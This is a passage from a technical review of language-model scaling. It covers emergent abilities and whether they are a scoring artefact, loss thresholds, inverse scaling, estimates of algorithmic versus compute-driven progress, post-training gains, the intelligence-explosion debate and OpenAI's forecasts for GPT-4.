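| 125 million | 7.0 | 33.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 43.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 51.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
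| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 67.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 79.3 | 100 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 0.4 |

Scores on factual questions and HellaSwag climbed steadily with model size, as they did on most tasks. None of the models could reverse a word, while scores on two-digit addition jumped, with six models close to useless and the largest nearly perfect. Part of that jump comes from the choice of sizes, because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, and each earlier step was less than threefold. But accuracy on addition also rose from 12 to 55 percent between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which is only a doubling.

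Memorized answers can't explain much of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. The method was unreliable, though. The largest model got about a quarter of four-digit problems right and a tenth of five-digit ones.

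Scores depended heavily on how many examples the prompt included. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15 percent with no examples, 73 percent with one and 55 percent with fifty. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly new abilities come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. On that view, larger models improve at many separate tasks because they become better at using examples. This fits GPT-3's results on the word puzzles, which it could rarely solve without examples.

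Henighan and colleagues examined the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers, not just their scores. On arithmetic and a simple factual question, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased, but the models' behavior still changed in recognizable phases. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models gave no president much probability. Larger ones favored George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

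### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wei and other Google researchers, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The addition scores follow this pattern. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. The definition implies that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

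Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Others came from standard benchmarks or from techniques that began to help only in large models:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
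| Answering truthfully where people often have false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning in math problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

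The threshold for a task varies with the model and how it was trained. On BIG-bench's arithmetic test, LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do better than chance, while GPT-3 needed 13 billion. After researchers trained a LaMDA model with only 40 million parameters on the intermediate steps of addition, it added eight-digit numbers better when it wrote its working in a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the scale at which abilities appear. Anyone who reads the table as a list of minimum sizes will overestimate the compute an ability requires.

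It was hard to tell whether a model failed a task because it was too small or because its method was unsuitable. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected its design, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design but beat chance once Google had scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Failure at one scale was therefore poor evidence that the approach would never work. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still failed dozens of BIG-bench tasks, which Wei and colleagues considered prime candidates for future emergence.

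### Sudden jumps from smooth progress

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three Stanford researchers, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. They distinguished two features that made emergence remarkable: it was sudden, and no one could predict where it would occur. They proposed that both can appear when researchers apply a harsh or all-or-nothing measure to a model that is improving steadily.

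Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

| Loss per token | Each token right | All ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

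As accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 percent, the exact-match score, which counts only completely correct answers, barely rises above zero. From 90 to 99 percent, the score more than doubles. The number of wrong tokens falls linearly throughout. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast because they can hide a weak ability completely. A model with a true exact-match accuracy of 0.1 percent has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

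Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. They rescored GPT-3-family models on arithmetic with measures that give partial credit, and found gradual improvement instead of jumps. They examined which scoring methods produced the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench. They also chose measures that made image-recognition and other vision networks appear to gain abilities suddenly. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

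GPT-3's three-digit addition scores allow a rough check. If each answer consists of three digits and errors are independent, the cube root of the score gives the accuracy per digit. This comes to 11 percent for the smallest model (about what random digits would achieve), 21 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. The final rise from 8 to 80 percent now looks much less dramatic, given a 13-fold increase in size. But accuracy per digit gained only 10 points over the first 54-fold increase in size and then 23 points in a single doubling. The scoring explains a large part of the jump in addition, but probably not all of it. (Some sums have four digits, and GPT-3's tokens often contain more than one digit, so the figures are only approximate.)

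Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They measured the loss on correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved even among models that scored near chance. But they argued that the lack of partial credit could not explain every jump, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation also covers these questions, since each is marked right or wrong, but the ten-token calculation doesn't apply to them.

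A more practical reply is that people care about whole answers, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A smooth measure is therefore useful to a forecaster only if it predicts whole-answer accuracy. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On a word-unscrambling task, this measure did not separate easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact-match accuracy. It also stopped improving in the larger models, even though exact-match accuracy rose.

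Even with a good smooth measure, the forecast has to be very precise. With ten-token answers, a forecast of 90 percent accuracy per token implies that 35 percent of answers are correct, while 93 percent implies 48 percent. With 100-token answers, both forecasts imply almost no correct answers, and most of the rise happens above 97 percent accuracy per token. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some jumps are predictable in principle, but predicting one is still difficult. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought that their work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

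Loss can also fall smoothly while a model gains individual skills in real jumps, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory of discrete skills. Gwern made a similar suggestion in a comment headed *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several statistics of a model's output, such as its vocabulary and word length. The changes occurred together and did not show in the loss curve. Because these statistics are continuous, scoring by right and wrong can't have produced the changes. But they occurred in small models during training, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens between one model size and the next.

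### Plotting ability against loss

The most direct challenge to the mirage explanation came from researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 sets of questions about every 43 billion tokens during training.

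On eight of the sets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (a set of math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then repeated the test on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25 percent scores

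(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

On every measure, the models showed knowledge of the answers only once their loss fell below 2.2. Before that, the Brier score did fall smoothly, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly. The score improved because the models became less confident in wrong answers, so its smooth fall was not evidence that they were gradually learning the right ones.

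Du and colleagues think that the four test sets where scores rose late are harder than the others. Another possible explanation is that the models had to learn how multiple-choice exams work before they could show their knowledge. The results for RACE, a reading test, count against this, because RACE also uses multiple choice with examples in the prompt and scores on it rose from the beginning.

Their evidence is good but narrow. The four late sets are two kinds of test, each in two languages, and the researchers tried continuous measures only on the exams. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, but none of these got clearly above chance on the late sets, so the evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mix of text.

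A threshold in loss does explain why abilities seem to appear at a certain size. If an ability begins at loss η and the amount of data is fixed, the scaling law L = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α implies that the model needs at least

N = N₀ · (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Training on more data lowers the loss and so lowers this size. That is why Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama could beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. But the formula doesn't help anyone find η before a model has crossed it. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute, misjudging η by 5 percent means misjudging the necessary compute by a factor of 2.7.

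### Tasks that get worse with scale

Some abilities decline as loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes 11 tasks where this happens, chosen from entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for examples. In one, the model must write a familiar proverb with a different last word, and larger models more often give the usual ending because they have memorized the proverb better. In another, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds. The examples in the prompt all describe wise bets that won or foolish bets that lost, so a model can learn the wrong rule, that winning makes a bet wise.

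In these cases, better prediction produces worse answers. Most text that begins a proverb finishes it in the usual way, and a model learns to predict that ending. Low loss on ordinary text does not guarantee that the model will follow an instruction that contradicts the pattern.

Many of the declines later reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. Only four got steadily worse with size, while performance on six followed a U shape, falling and then recovering. GPT-4 reversed the trend on hindsight neglect, according to OpenAI's technical report. A likely explanation is that medium-sized models can learn the tempting wrong rule, while larger ones can also work out the right one. Extrapolating a decline is therefore risky, as is extrapolating flat performance, because of emergence.

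The two patterns may be connected. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* sorts the questions in emergent tasks by difficulty. As models grow, scores on the hard questions fall and then recover, while scores on the easy ones rise, dip and rise again. At first the two trends cancel, which keeps the average flat. The average rises sharply once scores on the easy questions start rising again. Tracking groups of questions separately may therefore give some warning of a jump.

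### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

If loss alone determined ability, a large model and a small one trained for longer would perform equally well at the same loss. Du and colleagues' results support this. Their models of different sizes fell on the same curves of score against loss, and so did most results for the Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. The exception was the largest Llama early in training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

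Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that extended this finding. It found that models with equal loss had equal abilities if they had the same pretraining data, even when their size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer differed. This suggests that an overtrained small model is as able as a larger one with the same loss. It also means that a better architecture should improve abilities about as much as it improves loss.

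The condition excludes many comparisons people want to make. Two developers rarely use the same data, and each changes its data between models. A model trained on more code and mathematics may do better at both than its loss on general web text would suggest. Du and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after further training on a specific task, because their architectures differed. Post-training of that kind is now standard, so equal pretraining loss doesn't ensure equal abilities in the finished products.

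Two models with equal loss can still differ, because loss is an average. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how much information the averaging discards. They trained a small network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tasks from the first fifth of the model's training run. One version received the model's scores so far and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 words of ordinary text. A second received the scores and the average probability, and a third received only the scores.

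The version with the individual probabilities was the most accurate of the three on all ten main benchmarks. On eight of them, the version with the average did worse than the version with no information about loss. The version with the average may simply have used it poorly, and the language models used to train all three had at most 1 billion parameters. But the result is consistent with how averages work. A particular ability depends more on which predictions have improved than on how much the average has, and two models can reach the same average by improving on different predictions.

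## How much of the gain came from scale and how much from better methods?

Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same loss with much less compute. This algorithmic progress and the growth in scale both contributed to the gains of the early 2020s. Controlled experiments and statistical analyses of published models suggest that much of the gain required the two together.

### Effective compute

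If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer that uses five times as much compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute. To match this year's model with last year's methods, it would need 15 times last year's compute.

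Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A common estimate is that better methods make training three times as efficient each year, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by 15 each year. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for 59 percent of the growth (ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59) and better methods for 41 percent.

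"Methods" covers everything except the amount of compute, including architecture, training algorithm, the balance between model size and data, and data quality. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "software progress".

### Estimating progress from published models

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. All the results were for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more useful each year:

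L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b when actual compute stays fixed. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency rising by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 per year. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

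Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the fall in perplexity from one model to another among the factors behind it. Shapley values average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have changed.

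| Older model | Newer model | Due to more parameters and data | Due to better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs they examined, scale contributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. No pair of models in the dataset showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Scale also grew as methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, although some were clearly ahead. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reports a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the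 result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

### Removing one improvement at a time

If methods improved 22,000-fold, we should be able to identify the improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with ablation experiments, which involve replacing one part of a modern system with an older version and measuring how much worse the system performs. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

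| Modern choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW training algorithm | stochastic gradient descent | 1.87× |
| Rescaling numbers before each step of a layer | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

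These gains can't just be multiplied. When the team reversed four improvements at once to approximate the original transformer of 2017, multiplying the separate results gave an expected 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. A part designed for an older system can work badly in a modern one, so testing parts separately exaggerates their importance.

The team also compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that dominated language modeling before it. At this small scale, all the changes they tested produced a combined gain of about 7.9-fold. They multiplied this by estimates from other studies of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, which gave a total of 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' total is about 290 times larger.

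### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by training LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute. The transformer's loss fell more steeply, so its advantage grew. According to Epoch AI, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

When both methods follow power laws and the new one has a steeper slope, its efficiency gain grows with scale. If the old method's loss falls as C^(−p) and the new method's as C^(−q), with q larger than p, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a new model trained with compute C. The efficiency gain therefore grows as C^(q/p − 1). If p were 0.06 and q were 0.09, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by ten. If the slopes were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale, as it was for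 most of the smaller improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. (It comes from a trend across many notable models and is far below the estimate for GPT-4.)

| Improvement | Efficiency gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data as in Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
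| Everything else they tested | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

This total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate, although the paper's abstract gives 6,930. The largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates the curves by five orders of magnitude. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent of the efficiency gain would change the result more than threefold. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that transformers have received.

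Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 6.6-fold for 10²² FLOP, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.2. Their formula gives every architecture the same slope, so a growing advantage for transformers would probably appear as general progress over time. They also tested versions in which the slopes changed. These fitted almost as well, so their data couldn't show whether the slopes change.

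When a better method helps more at larger scale, there is no unique way to divide the gain between method and scale. Suppose a new architecture is 5 times as efficient as the old one in small runs and 350 times as efficient in large ones, roughly the range suggested for the transformer. A developer that changes architecture before scaling up would attribute a factor of 5 to the architecture and the rest of the gain to scaling. A developer that scales up first would attribute a factor of 350 to the architecture. Both end up with the same model, but their estimates of the architecture's contribution differ by a factor of 70. Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives a single number but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

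The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model, and progress can appear to continue for years after the algorithms have stopped changing. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all using the same method. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, assuming that the advantage of mixture-of-experts doesn't depend on scale.

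Developers with little compute have gained much less from better methods. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give hardware in a decade.

### Better data

Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two separately. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they judged the models by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

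At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 data consisted of pages linked from Reddit. The 2025 data came from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out text likely to improve a model. Changing both the data and the recipe gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han nevertheless found that the two improvements were mostly independent, meaning that better data helped regardless of the recipe, and vice versa. At about a third of the largest budget, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset accounted for 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores.

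Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than models trained on the 2019 data, probably because the benchmarks test ordinary English prose. The datasets might have ranked differently on programming tests.

Experiments with larger models also show big gains from better data. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion carefully filtered tokens scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 of the same size, which was trained with seven times as much compute. The DataComp-LM run used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousand times as much as Patel and Han's largest run.

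But filtering may help less as compute grows, because it leaves less data to train on. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that a popular filter for captioned images, which keeps about 10 percent of the data, helped at small training budgets but hurt at large ones, where the model saw each remaining example around 32 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large language models, if trained for long enough, benefit from text that filters would reject as poor. The transformer's advantage grows with scale while the advantage of filtering may shrink, so, as Patel and Han also point out, their ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 can't be assumed to hold for frontier models.

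Besides filtering data, AI developers pay to have it labeled. Millidge (2025) notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from AI developers as far as Millidge can tell. Developers also train models on text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance using 3 percent as much training compute. The 3 percent omits the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from that earlier, larger run.

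*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a skeptical essay, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay suggests this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from more efficient use of chips. The split is a guess, but it is compatible with Patel and Han's results.

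### Gains that needed little pretraining

Some of the most noticeable improvements of these years came after pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the human judgments, and training had three steps:

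1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate "reward model" to predict their preferences.
3. The language model answered 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

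Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Training the largest InstructGPT with human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

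Post-training made existing abilities easier to use, so the small model's success does not mean that it knew as much as the large one. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and it might follow a question with more questions. Post-training also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text back in, but some remained. No single figure for effective compute can therefore describe the efficiency gain, which was very large for user preference and slightly negative for some other tasks.

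Chain-of-thought prompting needed no additional training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt, so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

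"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested whether extra computation alone explained the gain from written reasoning. When the model instead wrote a row of dots the same length as the equation needed to solve the problem, it scored about the same as with no reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the model evidently had to use the written steps to reach the answer.

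Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. The technique required no extra training, but it would have been useless without the earlier scaling. InstructGPT's method, by contrast, worked even on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's survey cites a 2023 estimate that a single post-training technique typically improves performance as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute would. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute on some benchmarks.

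### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Epoch AI's current estimates for efficiency are rough. Its February 2026 survey lists 3× a year for pretraining, with an interval that has widened to 1.5×–64×. Ho's personal best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2×–50×. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November, gives a growth rate for training compute but none for efficiency.

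The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate comes from a line drawn through the most efficient models at each date. Such lines often rest on a few models and can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million× a year.

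Applying several of these rates to the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when training compute grew about 67-fold, shows how much the answer depends on the choice:

| Source of the rate | What it measures | Gain a year | Gain over 34 months | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public recipes and datasets, small models | 1.57× | 4× | 77% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | mainly architecture, compared with LSTMs | 2.1× | 8× | 67% |
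| Ho and colleagues | all pretraining methods | 3× | 22× | 57% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | all training, in recent years | 10× | 680× | 39% |

The last rate probably doesn't suit this period, because post-training was a much smaller part of development then. Gundlach and colleagues' rate probably understates compute's contribution, since GPT-3 was already a transformer and transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew through scaling. Compute therefore probably contributed more than better pretraining methods to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The evidence doesn't justify a precise share, because Ho and colleagues' original interval alone allows anything from 45 to 72 percent.

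Better methods still produced large gains at fixed compute. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 despite similar training compute. Comparing it with the trend for other GPT models implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. Progress therefore did not come from scale alone, though efficiency would not have improved at the same rate without any scaling.

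### Would methods keep improving without more compute?

In 2026 researchers debated what scale-dependent methods imply about a "software intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods faster and faster, even though the supply of chips barely grows. Many models of the scenario depend on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

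Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. An estimate of r based on past growth in efficiency would be too high if much of that growth came from training existing methods with more compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. The effect could be larger, because two studies found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale, to 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs.

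Forethought argues that this makes a legal limit on the size of training runs more effective than people had thought, because better methods would weaken the limit more slowly. But it also sees a case for the opposite conclusion about an intelligence explosion. Larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so past progress at small scales may be a poor guide to how many improvements remain to be found at large ones.

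In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that the bias is probably small in the figures AI companies use internally. A company is likely to compare this year's methods with last year's, not with LSTMs, and compute grows only a few-fold in between. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. Last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. Retesting the new methods at last year's scale gives a 2.5-fold gain.

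That correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, much less than the near-halving in Forethought's calculation. It could still matter if r is close to 1. Davidson calls on companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

Finding better methods also takes compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Much of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods therefore also depended on growing supplies of compute, even where the methods work equally well at every scale.

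## How accurate have capability forecasts based on scale been?

Developers have predicted a model's loss very accurately before finishing its training run. Predictions of test scores have been less reliable, and most of the large errors have underestimated progress. Predicting when AI will transform the economy is harder still, because such forecasts combine many uncertain assumptions, and a mistake about one can shift the predicted date by a decade or more.

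### Predicting GPT-4

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI developed training methods that behave predictably as models grow. It could then forecast the result by fitting

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. A factor of 10,000 is far beyond most published tests of scaling laws, such as the 250-fold extrapolation for image models. OpenAI published a graph of the fit but not its constants, so outsiders can't work out exactly how small the error was.

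OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. For a set of problems P, it found that

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

where E_P is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that this average is 3 for a model with a thousandth of the final compute, and halves with each tenfold increase. A value of 3 corresponds to a typical pass rate of e^(−3), or 5 percent. The next three values, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, correspond to 22, 47 and 69 percent. A steady power law can therefore describe a model that goes from failing nearly always to succeeding most of the time.

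OpenAI based this forecast on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

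The method works only for problems that every small model can solve at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It also doesn't help when a trend reverses, as it did on hindsight neglect, the betting task on which earlier models got worse with size but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI's report gives no advance forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 percent of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10 percent.

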